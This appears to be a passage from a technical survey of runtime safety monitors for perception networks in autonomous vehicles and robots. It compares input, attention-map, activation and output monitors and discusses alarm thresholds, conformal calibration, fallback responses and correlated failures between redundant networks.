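These figures are for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions. The false-alarm rate in normal conditions stayed at or below the chosen level, which supports the method for setting the threshold. The rate was higher in altered conditions because the images were unfamiliar even when the car drove well. At the 5% setting, 405 alarms in altered conditions came before a failure and 1,027 did not, so about seven in ten were false.

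The test also favoured a novelty detector, because unfamiliar weather and lighting caused the failures. SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as closer to the event, but Stocco and Calzana warn that this may be partly an artefact of their simulation. The weather built up gradually, so the images were often abnormal long before the car left the road.

### Which pixels influence the output

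An image can look entirely normal and still cause a failure if the primary network is badly trained. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, designed a monitor for such cases. It uses an attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the primary network's output. For a network f and an image x, the map is the gradient

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

A large value at a pixel in the map means that a small change to that pixel would noticeably change the steering angle. Single gradients are noisy, so ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps. The large values tend to be concentrated on the edges of the lane during normal driving, but more of them may fall on the background before a failure.

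Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of turning the maps into a score: their average brightness, their change from one frame to the next, and the error of an autoencoder trained on normal maps. They set the threshold from a gamma distribution, as in SelfOracle, and compared the two monitors on 349 failures. Adverse weather and lighting caused about a third of these. The rest occurred in sunshine, with 20 driving networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by mislabelling training data. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor caught three seconds ahead. The ThirdEye results use the frame-to-frame score, and the results for both monitors use the highest score in a one-second window.

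| Cause of failure | ThirdEye | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and lighting | 100% | 77% |
| Milder weather | 94% | 93% |
| Damaged network in sunshine | 100% | 54% |
| Average | 98% | 75% |

ThirdEye's alarms were also more precise, at 44% on average compared with 31% for SelfOracle, but in milder weather the two monitors caught nearly the same share of failures. The gap in failures caught was widest for the damaged networks. It grew when SelfOracle averaged its scores over the window, as in its original design, and caught only 3% of those failures three seconds ahead. In one case the car drove straight on at a bend, and SelfOracle's error rose above the threshold only after the car had left the road and the camera showed an unfamiliar scene.

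The 100% figure for damaged networks probably overstates what ThirdEye could do in practice. Stocco and colleagues set its alarm threshold using the healthy network. A damaged network may produce unusual attention maps throughout a drive, even on stretches it handles well, so an alarm may show that the network has changed without predicting a particular failure. That would still be useful before release, but it might not tell a driver when to take over.

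SelfOracle's poor result also doesn't apply to every monitor that reads only images. If developers train a monitor on a particular network's recorded failures, as Daftry and colleagues did, it can learn that this network fails at right-hand bends. An autoencoder trained only on normal images can't learn this.

### Internal activations

Activations are the values that a network's internal units produce while it processes an input. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an early method for recording which activations are normal. The monitor stores which neurons near the output were on or off for every training image that the network got right. At run time, it raises an alarm if the pattern for a new image differs from every stored pattern by more than a set number of neurons. Looking up a pattern is fast, but if the network confidently mistakes a truck for a car, its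 last layers may show an ordinary car pattern, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

Newer monitors learn from failure labels instead, and most work on camera images has used the last layer of the detector's feature-extracting part, the backbone. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* that this layer was a poor choice for lidar. A lidar detector sorts the laser points into a grid, which the backbone then processes in several steps, usually at decreasing resolution. Most of the grid is empty, and a distant pedestrian may account for only a few points. Far fewer than 1% of the activations in the last layer were above zero.

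They therefore trained the same kind of monitor, a small convolutional network, on activations from different depths. They labeled each frame by whether the detector had missed at least one object. They tested two detectors, PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes, a larger dataset of city driving.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC, KITTI | AUROC, nuScenes | Time on a graphics processor |
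|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 | 11.5 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 2.0 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.8 ms |
| All three, at reduced resolution | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.0 ms |
| Summary statistics of the last layer | 0.600 | 0.732 | – |

Both earlier stages beat the last layer by about 0.03 to 0.04. The likely reason is that early layers still contain faint traces of objects that later layers filter out, because the later layers are trained to keep what the detector needs to draw its boxes. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the few points from that person may still be in the grid but have no visible effect on the last layer.

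Some of the AUROC may instead come from recognising crowded scenes, not signs that the detector is failing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The grid comes before any of the backbone's processing, so a monitor that reads it is close to an input-only monitor. The grid shows how crowded the scene is, and a frame with many objects is more likely to contain at least one miss.

The advantage of early layers does not carry over fully to cameras. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a monitor that reads all four stages of a camera detector's backbone and learns how much weight to give each. With the detector Faster R-CNN, the monitor gave the earliest stage almost no weight. On KITTI it gave half the weight to the second stage, and on BDD100K, a more varied driving dataset, two thirds to the third. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper features hold up better when weather and lighting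 vary. The weights are only a rough guide to what the monitor relies on, but the results are consistent with the lidar tests, in which the last layer alone was not the best choice.

Keser and Knoll also compared internal and output signals on the same frames. The label was again whether the detector had missed any object, and the table gives AUROC.

| Detector and data | Confidence scores | Last layer | All four stages |
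|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

On KITTI, activations were clearly more informative than confidence. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, confidence did slightly better than the last layer, and reading all four stages added only about 0.01 to the score. This is modest evidence for using internal activations, at least for this label. The confidence monitor here was trained, and it did much better than the untrained rule of taking the highest score in each lidar frame, which did worse than chance.

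### Following activations over time

All of these activation monitors judge one frame at a time, although many failures develop gradually, as when a cyclist passes behind a parked van. *TRIM*, the paper introduced earlier for its test of confidence scores, describes a monitor that follows activations across frames. Yatbaz and colleagues attached it to a frozen CenterPoint detector at two blocks of the backbone and at the "neck", a later part that prepares features for drawing boxes.

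Storing full activation maps for several frames would take a lot of memory, so TRIM summarises each map. The three places have 128, 256 and 256 channels, each a map of one learned feature. For every channel, TRIM computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers per frame. A small temporal convolutional network, which combines information from successive time steps, takes the numbers from the current frame and the three before it. At two frames per second, the four frames span 1.5 seconds. The network outputs the probability that the detector is missing a road user in the corridor ahead.

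Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 22,507 frames, including 3,040 failures, with no scene appearing in both training and testing. The best version used only the two backbone blocks and had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor with a single frame. The neck alone scored 0.637, which again suggests that late features carry less information about misses. When the monitor used the neck and both backbone blocks, adding more than one earlier frame made little difference.

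Adding temporal information improves the monitor only slightly, and the monitor is still far from usable on its own. The next table shows the best version's false-alarm rate at several levels of detection coverage.

| Detection coverage | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

To catch 80% of the failures in the test set, about 734, TRIM would also raise false alarms on about 2,560 of the 5,101 frames without a miss. It would flag more than half of all frames, and only about 22% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight extra signal to combine with other evidence.

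They also trained versions to predict misses in later frames. The AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. Such predictions might give a car time to slow down. However, a detector that misses a pedestrian now will often still miss the same pedestrian half a second later, so part of the measured performance may come from errors that had already begun.

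TRIM's AUROC of 0.704 is lower than the 0.933 that Yatbaz and colleagues got in 2024 with the same type of detector and the same data collection, but the gap does not show that TRIM is a worse monitor. The 2024 label counted a miss anywhere around the car and required a tight match between box and object, while TRIM's label counts only misses in the corridor ahead and accepts a prediction within three metres. TRIM also uses summary statistics instead of full maps. The gap does suggest that predicting the misses that matter most to the car is harder than predicting whether anything went wrong.

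### The output

Output monitors are the easiest to attach, because they need nothing from inside the primary network. For a classifier, the usual signals are confidence (the highest class probability), entropy and disagreement. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities p₁, …, p_K are spread over all K classes:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.11, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give about 0.90. The maximum for three classes, when all are equally likely, is about 1.10. Entropy uses the whole distribution, but it comes from the same probabilities as confidence. When the network is confidently wrong, confidence is high and entropy is low, so neither gives a warning.

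To measure disagreement, a monitor needs more than one output to compare. Developers can train several networks, as in the ensemble that Rabiee and Biswas tested, or get several outputs from one network. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Schotschneider and colleagues describe, the system runs the same network repeatedly on one image and switches off a random part of it each time. If the outputs vary widely, the prediction is probably unreliable. Each output requires a full run of the network.

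For object detection, all three signals share the gap described earlier, because they describe boxes and a missed pedestrian may have none. A detector first proposes many candidate boxes, scores them, discards those with low scores and merges those that overlap. If a pedestrian's only candidate scored 0.2 and was discarded, a monitor that reads the candidates before this step could still use it. However, Yatbaz and colleagues point out in *TRIM* that a missed object may not leave even a candidate. An ensemble helps if at least one member finds the pedestrian, but if every member misses it, their agreement gives no sign of the error.

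<br>

A monitor can catch some missed objects by comparing successive frames, since a real object rarely vanishes from one frame to the next. Dario and colleagues mention a monitor that checks a detector's output for disappearing objects, sudden changes of label, and boxes of implausible size or position. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) uses a related idea for SAM 3, a model that follows a chosen object through a video. Its failure detector has one channel for frames in which SAM 3 outlines the object and another for runs of frames in which it outlines nothing. An empty output is informative there because someone marked the object at the start. A road detector isn't told in advance which people it should find, so this kind of check can catch a pedestrian the detector loses but not one it never found.

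### Access, cost and dependence on the primary network

The observation points differ in what they require and in how much they share with the primary network.

| What the monitor reads | Access needed at run time | Added computing | Earliest alarm | Shared with the primary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, trained on failures | Sensor data | A separate network | Before the output | Input, often training data |
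| Image, trained on normal driving | Sensor data | An autoencoder | Before the output | Input, often training data |
| Attention maps | Weights and gradients | 20 gradient calculations per image | After the output | Input and all learned features |
| Activations | Internal layers | A small network | Once the chosen layers have run | Input and features up to those layers |
| Confidence or entropy | Output scores | Almost none | After the output | The whole network |
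| Disagreement | Several outputs | Several full runs | After all the runs | Some or all of the network, often training data |

Limited access to the detector can determine what a monitor observes, regardless of which signal would be most accurate. A carmaker that buys a finished detector from a supplier may receive only boxes and scores, so its monitor cannot use attention maps or activations. A monitor that reads activations also depends on the detector's exact design, so even a change in the number of channels means building a new monitor.

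Schotschneider and colleagues write that methods based on internal activations often need a lot of computing, but recent ones need little because they reuse work the detector has already done. Keser and Knoll's monitor has 1.8 million parameters and runs in under a millisecond. TRIM's temporal network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics adds less than a millisecond on a graphics processor. Monitors that read early layers at full resolution are slower. In the 2024 lidar test, the monitor that read the grid took 54 milliseconds without a graphics processor, compared with 5 milliseconds for the one that read the last layer.

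Averaging a monitor's score over several frames adds to the delay from computing time, because the older, normal frames keep the average low when a failure starts suddenly. Stocco and colleagues found that taking the highest score in each one-second window worked better than taking the mean, for both ThirdEye and SelfOracle, even though they had to raise the threshold to limit false alarms.

Reusing the detector's features reduces the computation a monitor needs, but it also limits which failures the monitor can catch. Let z(x) be the activations that the monitor reads for an input x, and g the monitor's scoring function. If a scene with a pedestrian and the same scene without one produce identical activations, so that z(x₁) = z(x₂), then g(z(x₁)) = g(z(x₂)), and training cannot teach the monitor to tell the two scenes apart. Activations are rarely identical, but a very small difference is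 hard to learn from a few thousand failures. The risk grows the deeper the layer the monitor reads, since each layer can discard information that later layers cannot restore.

Zimmermann and colleagues address this limit by adding features from a separate, general-purpose vision model. A monitor that reads the raw image also avoids it, because the image still contains the pedestrian's pixels. But that monitor has to learn which pixels matter, and if it trains on the same images as the detector, it may learn to ignore the same people.

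## Turning a reliability score into an alarm and a response

A monitor usually outputs a score, so developers set a threshold and the monitor raises an alarm when the estimated risk is above it. A lower threshold catches more of the primary network's failures but also rejects more of its correct outputs, and only a better score can reduce both missed failures and false alarms.

### What rare failures do to alarms

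Suppose the primary network fails on 1 frame in 1,000, and the monitor has a detection coverage of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% at the chosen threshold. In 100,000 frames there are 100 failures and 99,900 correct outputs. The monitor catches 90 of the failures and rejects 4,995 of the correct outputs, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are right. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 100,000 frames in less than an hour.

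The false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.09% for half the alarms to be right at the same coverage. Current monitors can be far above this. The lidar monitor TRIM, for example, had a rate of 64% at 90% coverage.

Whether 1.8% is too low depends on the response. Let p be the probability that the primary network is wrong, C the cost of responding needlessly, and L the harm that the response prevents when the network really is wrong. Responding is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives the threshold

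p > C / (C + L)

In the example, acting on an alarm makes sense if the harm it prevents is more than about 55 times the harm a needless response causes. Easing off the accelerator may well meet this condition, while emergency braking with a lorry behind may not. A system can therefore use a low threshold for a mild response and a higher one for a drastic response. The formula works only if p matches the real frequency of failures, but many monitor scores only rank frames by risk.

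### Filtering over several frames

A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only after the score has been above the threshold for several frames in a row. If the rule requires three frames and the frames are independent, the false-alarm rate in the example would drop from 5% to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which is about 12 false alarms in 100,000 frames instead of 4,995. But for a failure that lasts three frames, coverage would also drop, from 90% to 0.9³, or 73%.

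Consecutive frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. If a reflection in a puddle causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next. Suppose that a false alarm is followed by another 80% of the time. The filtered rate is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, or about 3,200 frames. These frames form roughly 640 separate episodes in under an hour, and the car would still respond needlessly to each one.

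Misses persist for the same reason. If the monitor overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes, ten more frames of the same pedestrian may not help. Filtering also adds a delay that depends on the frame rate. The third frame comes 0.07 seconds after the first at 30 frames per second, but one second after it at the two frames per second that TRIM used.

### Setting the threshold from known failures

Developers often adjust the threshold on test data until the monitor misses few failures. With only a few dozen failures to test on, a good result may be luck. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, offer a method that keeps the miss rate (one minus the detection coverage) below a chosen level. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that compares a new case with a set of earlier ones by rank. Their score measures safety, so a low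 value means danger. The method has four steps:

1. Collect M failures that played no part in training, and compute the score of each one. This is the calibration set.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate ε*, and set ε = ε* − 1/(M + 1).
3. For each new input, count the calibration failures that have a lower score. Call this number N.
4. Compute q = (N + 1)/(M + 1), and raise an alarm if q ≤ 1 − ε.

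A small random correction deals with tied scores. If the new input is a failure of the same kind as those in the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. This leads to the guarantee

P(no alarm | failure) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1) = ε*

With a target of 5% and 30 calibration failures, ε is 0.05 − 1/31, or about 0.018. The monitor stays silent only if the new input looks safer than all 30 known failures. A new failure has a 1/31 chance of doing so, or about 3.2%, which is within the target. With 100 failures, the monitor can stay silent whenever an input looks safer than at least 96 of them, so it raises fewer false alarms.

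With 19 or fewer failures, the method can meet a 5% target only by raising an alarm every time. Luo and colleagues prove that other rules based on the ranking do little better. With nine failures, any such rule must have a false-alarm rate of at least 50% to meet the same target.

The first test of the method used recorded drives, where the task was to warn that another vehicle would come too close. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1% on one of the two datasets. In a second test, the score was a neural network's estimate of whether a robot would manage to grasp an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor missed 5% of the failed grasps and rejected 11% of the good ones.

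They then replaced the grasping score with random numbers. The miss rate still met the target, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps. The guarantee therefore holds for any score, even a useless one, and only the false alarm rate distinguishes a good monitor from a bad one.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With 30 independent failures and the threshold at the highest of their scores, the resulting monitor has a 0.95³⁰ = 21% chance of missing more than 5% of failures. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 failures, which is still far fewer than the roughly 600 required by the standard statistical bound that Luo and colleagues use for comparison.

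### When new failures differ from the old ones

The method assumes that the calibration failures and the new failure are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Luo and colleagues pooled and shuffled their data before each test, so the assumption held by design. On the road, the calibration failures all come first, and conditions may change afterwards.

The guarantee still holds if failures become more or less frequent, because the method uses only failures to set the threshold, but it no longer holds if the mix of failure types changes. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of failures in dry weather and 32% in rain, and a tenth of the calibration failures happened in rain. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, as intended. In a wet month when half the failures happen in rain, the same monitor with the same threshold misses 17%. If a kind of failure is missing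 from the calibration set, the method guarantees no limit on its miss rate.

Luo and colleagues point out that developers need only about 50 failures to recalibrate. But if 1 frame in 1,000 is a failure, finding 50 takes about 50,000 frames with known answers, and more if each failure has to come from a different scene to avoid near-copies.

Someone also has to notice when recalibration is necessary. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test of standard shift indicators on eight prediction tasks outside robotics. The indicators detected a distribution shift in all eight, but their readings barely correlated with how badly the conformal guarantee failed (a correlation of at most 0.19). *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tracks the deployed model's expected error. After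 an alarm, the operator may stop using the model and retrain it.

Many robot monitors use successful runs for calibration instead, because these are easier to collect. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. The guarantee in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, limits the share of successful runs that set off an alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for a small calibration set and describes its error level as approximate.

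The guarantee of Luo and colleagues applies to a single check, but a vehicle consults its monitor many times per trip. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adapts their method to repeated checks along a whole trajectory.

### Alarms that come early enough

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to respond. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) takes three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour. The vehicle covers about 40 metres in that time, before any braking starts. A monitor that judges only the current frame may recognise the error too late.

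Their monitor forecasts a safety measure instead. In the main test, a neural network steered a simulated aircraft along a runway using camera images, and the aircraft had to stay within five metres of the centreline. The safety measure was

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 metres

so a value of zero or more is a violation. A forecasting network receives recent values of y, the steering network's recent outputs, and conditions such as cloud cover. It predicts a range of possible values for each of the next three seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest predicted value reaches zero. Developers control the monitor's caution by choosing which part of the range to use. The median gives fewer false alarms, and the 99.5% quantile, a near-worst case, gives fewer misses.

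The table shows the results for the best of four forecasting networks. Recall here is the share of violations predicted.

| Requirement | Precision, median | Recall, median | Precision, near-worst case | Recall, near-worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of centreline | 99% | 99% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 80% | 62% | 31% | 93% |
| Simulated car within 5 m of centreline | 88% | 63% | 61% | 99% |

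Heading violations were rarer than centreline violations, which helps explain the lower precision. Each forecast took about two milliseconds on a graphics processor. Forecasts for 12 seconds ahead were generally less accurate.

The centreline result is probably too optimistic. Sharifi and colleagues report that the aircraft often followed an imaginary line more than five metres from the real one, so many of the violations the monitor "predicted" had probably already begun. The monitor also needs recent values of the true distance, so the vehicle must have another way to measure it, such as satellite positioning. The method has the advantage of ignoring harmless errors. If a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance, no alarm is necessary.

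*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) applies forecasting to robot arms. ReAP monitors a policy, the network that turns camera images into movements. A failure is a task that goes wrong for any reason, so the results include more than perception errors.

ReAP combines a detector, which scores the current image for signs of failure, with a predictor. The predictor takes the same image and the policy's proposed movements, and estimates what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after those movements. The detector's final layer then scores this predicted summary, so ReAP can raise an alarm before the robot moves. Training requires only a label for whether each run succeeded. The target risk is zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from zero to one during a failed run.

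ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.80 across four robot policies tested in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of detection coverage and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. The next table gives the counts for two policies, OpenVLA and π₀, from one training run. It compares ReAP's normal rule, which raises an alarm when either part does, with a rule that requires both.

| | OpenVLA | π₀ |
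|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, either part | 62 of 75 | 51 of 60 |
| False alarms, either part | 21 of 75 | 3 of 90 |
| Failures caught, both parts | 41 of 75 | 38 of 60 |
| False alarms, both parts | 6 of 75 | 1 of 90 |

Liu and colleagues set each part's threshold to give false alarms on about 15% of successful runs. When either part can raise the alarm, the combined false alarm rate can reach 30%, and for OpenVLA it was 28%.

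For OpenVLA, setting the detector's threshold separately for each moment of a run gave early alarms but a balanced accuracy of only 0.62, because a successful run has many moments at which a false alarm can occur. A threshold based on the largest deviation in each whole run raised the balanced accuracy to 0.74, but the alarms came much later.

ReAP's alarm preceded the start of the failures it caught by an average of 8% of the run's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π₀. These figures are approximate because another AI model estimated from the images when each failure began. The detector takes 9.7 milliseconds per image, and the predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needs.

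On OpenVLA tasks that were not in the training data, balanced accuracy dropped from 0.77 to 0.68, even though Liu and colleagues had recalibrated the thresholds on those tasks. On three real-robot tasks with 40 test runs each, balanced accuracy was 0.71, 0.80 and 0.90. The robot did not respond to the alarms in these runs, so the experiment does not show how many failures a response would have prevented.

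### Choosing another route

The earliest response is to avoid places where perception is likely to fail. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that does this for a wheeled robot. One network finds the parts of the camera image where the robot's distance estimates are probably wrong. Two more networks predict whether those errors would make the robot collide or get stuck, and the system accepts a warning only if both networks' outputs support it.

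The planner stores a travel time and a probability of failure for each path on its map, then picks the route with the lowest expected time, including delays from failures. Suppose a corridor with a glass wall takes 60 seconds but has a 5% chance of a failure that adds 600 seconds. Its expected time is 60 + 0.05 × 600 = 90 seconds, so the planner would choose a safe detour that takes 80 seconds.

Rabiee and colleagues compared the planner with one that learns to avoid a place only after failing there.

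| Test | Tasks | Completed with predicted failures | Completed with past failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The system correctly predicted just over 70% of each kind of failure in the simulated city. Most of its mistakes involved obstacles that looked very different from those in the training data.

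The planner also has the problem of repeated evidence. Each time the robot passes along a path and predicts a failure with probability p, the system updates its belief by the formula

new log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) + old log-odds − initial log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. If the initial probability of failure is 1% and the robot predicts a failure with probability 70%, the belief rises to 70%. A second identical prediction raises it to 99.8%. That second increase is right only if the two predictions are independent evidence, and a second look at the same wall in the same light adds very little new evidence.

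Rerouting works for lasting hazards such as glass walls and reflective floors. It cannot help when a pedestrian steps into the road or when there is only one route.

### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Slowing down is often the mildest response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter and gives the perception network more frames before the vehicle reaches an obstacle. Slowing down doesn't help if the network never detects the obstacle, and a car that suddenly slows on a motorway may be hit from behind.

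Stopping is safer for a delivery robot on a pavement than for a car in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. A drone can hover, but if it uses its camera to hold its position, the failure that caused the alarm may also make hovering unsafe. Frequent stops also reduce driving time, by 80% for the simulated car described earlier.

The fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on the perception that has just failed. To pull over to the hard shoulder, the car must find the shoulder and detect whether it is empty. A car with a failed camera might still use lidar for this, or follow a path that it checked before the alarm.

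The planner in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* guarantees safety only if perception was reliable at every step until the fallback began. If the alarm is late, the vehicle may already have acted on false information and reached a position from which no safe fallback exists.

Handing control to the driver avoids the need for an automatic manoeuvre, but it takes the longest. The driver has to look up, understand the situation and take over, perhaps in the same fog or glare that caused the camera system to fail. There may be little time to do this. NHTSA found that some Tesla drivers got no alert until immediately before the crash. A driver who has had 55 false alarms for every real warning may also not react to the next one. If the driver doesn't respond, the vehicle still needs a way to slow down or stop by itself.

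## The probability that both networks fail together

Let F be the event that the primary network is wrong about an input, and S the event that the monitor stays silent. A silent failure happens when both occur, and its probability is

P(F and S) = P(F) × P(S given F)

P(F) is the primary failure rate, and P(S given F) is one minus the detection coverage, so this is the earlier residual hazard formula in other symbols. It holds exactly for any primary network and monitor.

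P(S given F) can differ greatly from P(S), because a monitor is silent on most inputs when most outputs are right. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the monitor was silent on 875, so P(S) was 87.5%. But it was silent on only 20 of the 100 failures, so P(S given F) was 20%. If F and S were statistically independent, the two figures would be equal, and the monitor would do no better than random alarms. Independence between a primary network and its monitor therefore has to be defined more narrowly, to mean that the monitor is no more likely to miss a failure on inputs where the primary network often fails than on inputs where it seldom fails.

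### Measuring the two factors separately

As noted earlier, a monitor's coverage depends on the primary network. A developer therefore can't reliably estimate the rate of silent failures by measuring P(F) on the primary network alone and then testing the monitor on a convenient collection of failures, perhaps from an older detector. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this shortcut "illusory" for that reason, and they also explain why it is attractive. To show that silent failures occur less than once in a million inputs, the developer would only have to show that the primary network fails less than once in 1,000 inputs and that the monitor misses less than one failure in 1,000. Each of these takes far less testing than the one-in-a-million claim.

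Suppose a monitor misses 10% of the failures that blur causes and 70% of those in which a pedestrian is partly hidden. In the test collection, blur caused 80% of the old detector's failures and partly hidden pedestrians accounted for the rest, so the monitor missed 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22% of all failures. The developer then replaces the detector but keeps the same monitor. The new detector copes better with blur, which causes only 20% of its failures, so the monitor now misses 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70% = 58%. If the new detector fails on 1% of inputs, the developer predicts a residual hazard of 0.0022 from the old miss rate, but the actual hazard is 0.0058.

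The direct remedy is to run both networks on representative inputs and count how many of the current primary network's failures the monitor catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which the primary network fails on about 200 of 100,000 images. If the monitor detects 85 of those failures, the measured coverage is 42.5%, but the paper credits the monitor with only about 30%, the lower limit at 99.99% confidence. The gap is wide because the coverage estimate is based on only the 200 failures, not all 100,000 images.

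### Two networks with correlated errors

How much a shared tendency to fail can cost is easiest to see with two networks that do the same task. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving…*, derive the probability that both are wrong at once. For each network, let I be 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The average of I₁ is the first network's failure rate p₁, and the average of the product I₁ × I₂ is the probability that both are wrong. The covariance is by definition the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so

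P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + Cov(I₁, I₂)

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If both networks have the same failure rate p, this gives

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation works when p is small. The p² term is the probability that both networks fail if their failures are independent, and even a weak correlation can make the other term much larger. The table uses a failure rate of 0.001 for each network.

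| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Compared with independence | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 times | 1,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 11 times | 91-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.000101 | 101 times | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.000600 | 600 times | 1.7-fold |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation close to 0.6 between their most diverse networks on small image collections. At a correlation of 0.6, the second network is wrong about 60% of the time when the first one is, so adding it reduces the rate at which the system has no right answer by only about 40%.

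Correlation between failures limits the benefit of adding more networks. Gottschalk and colleagues apply the formula again, treating the joint failure of the first two networks as one event and the failure of a third as the other. If both correlations are 0.01, the probability that all three are wrong is about ρ√ρ × p, or 0.001p, which is 1,000 times lower than for a single network. If the three networks were independent and p were 0.001, the probability would be a million times lower.

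A low correlation can also mislead when the failure rates differ. Suppose one network fails on 0.1% of inputs and the other fails on 10%, including every input on which the first fails. The second network then adds no protection, yet the correlation is only about 0.095, because the first network succeeds on most of the inputs where the second fails. Developers who report a correlation should therefore include both failure rates, or report the joint failure rate instead.

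### Why separate development does not give independence

The formula shows the effect of correlation but not what causes it. One explanation, from the 1980s, concerns ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Its supporters hoped that programs written separately would also fail independently.

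Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that this does not follow. They imagine a large population of programs that teams could have written for the same task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. If two teams work without any contact, their programs amount to two random draws from the population, and the probability that both fail on the particular input x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, with E for the average, gives

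P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program, so (E[θ])² would be the probability that two programs fail together if their failures were independent. The actual probability is (E[θ])² plus the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins tossed under the same condition. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Although neither coin affects the other, if one lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails, which raises the expected chance of tails for the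 other coin.

The coins differ only slightly from independence because the two conditions are so similar. Software can depart from it much further, since most programs handle most inputs correctly and the failures are concentrated on a few. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. The easiest accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while a randomly chosen program fails on the others with probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. On average, a program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.000034, but the actual figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

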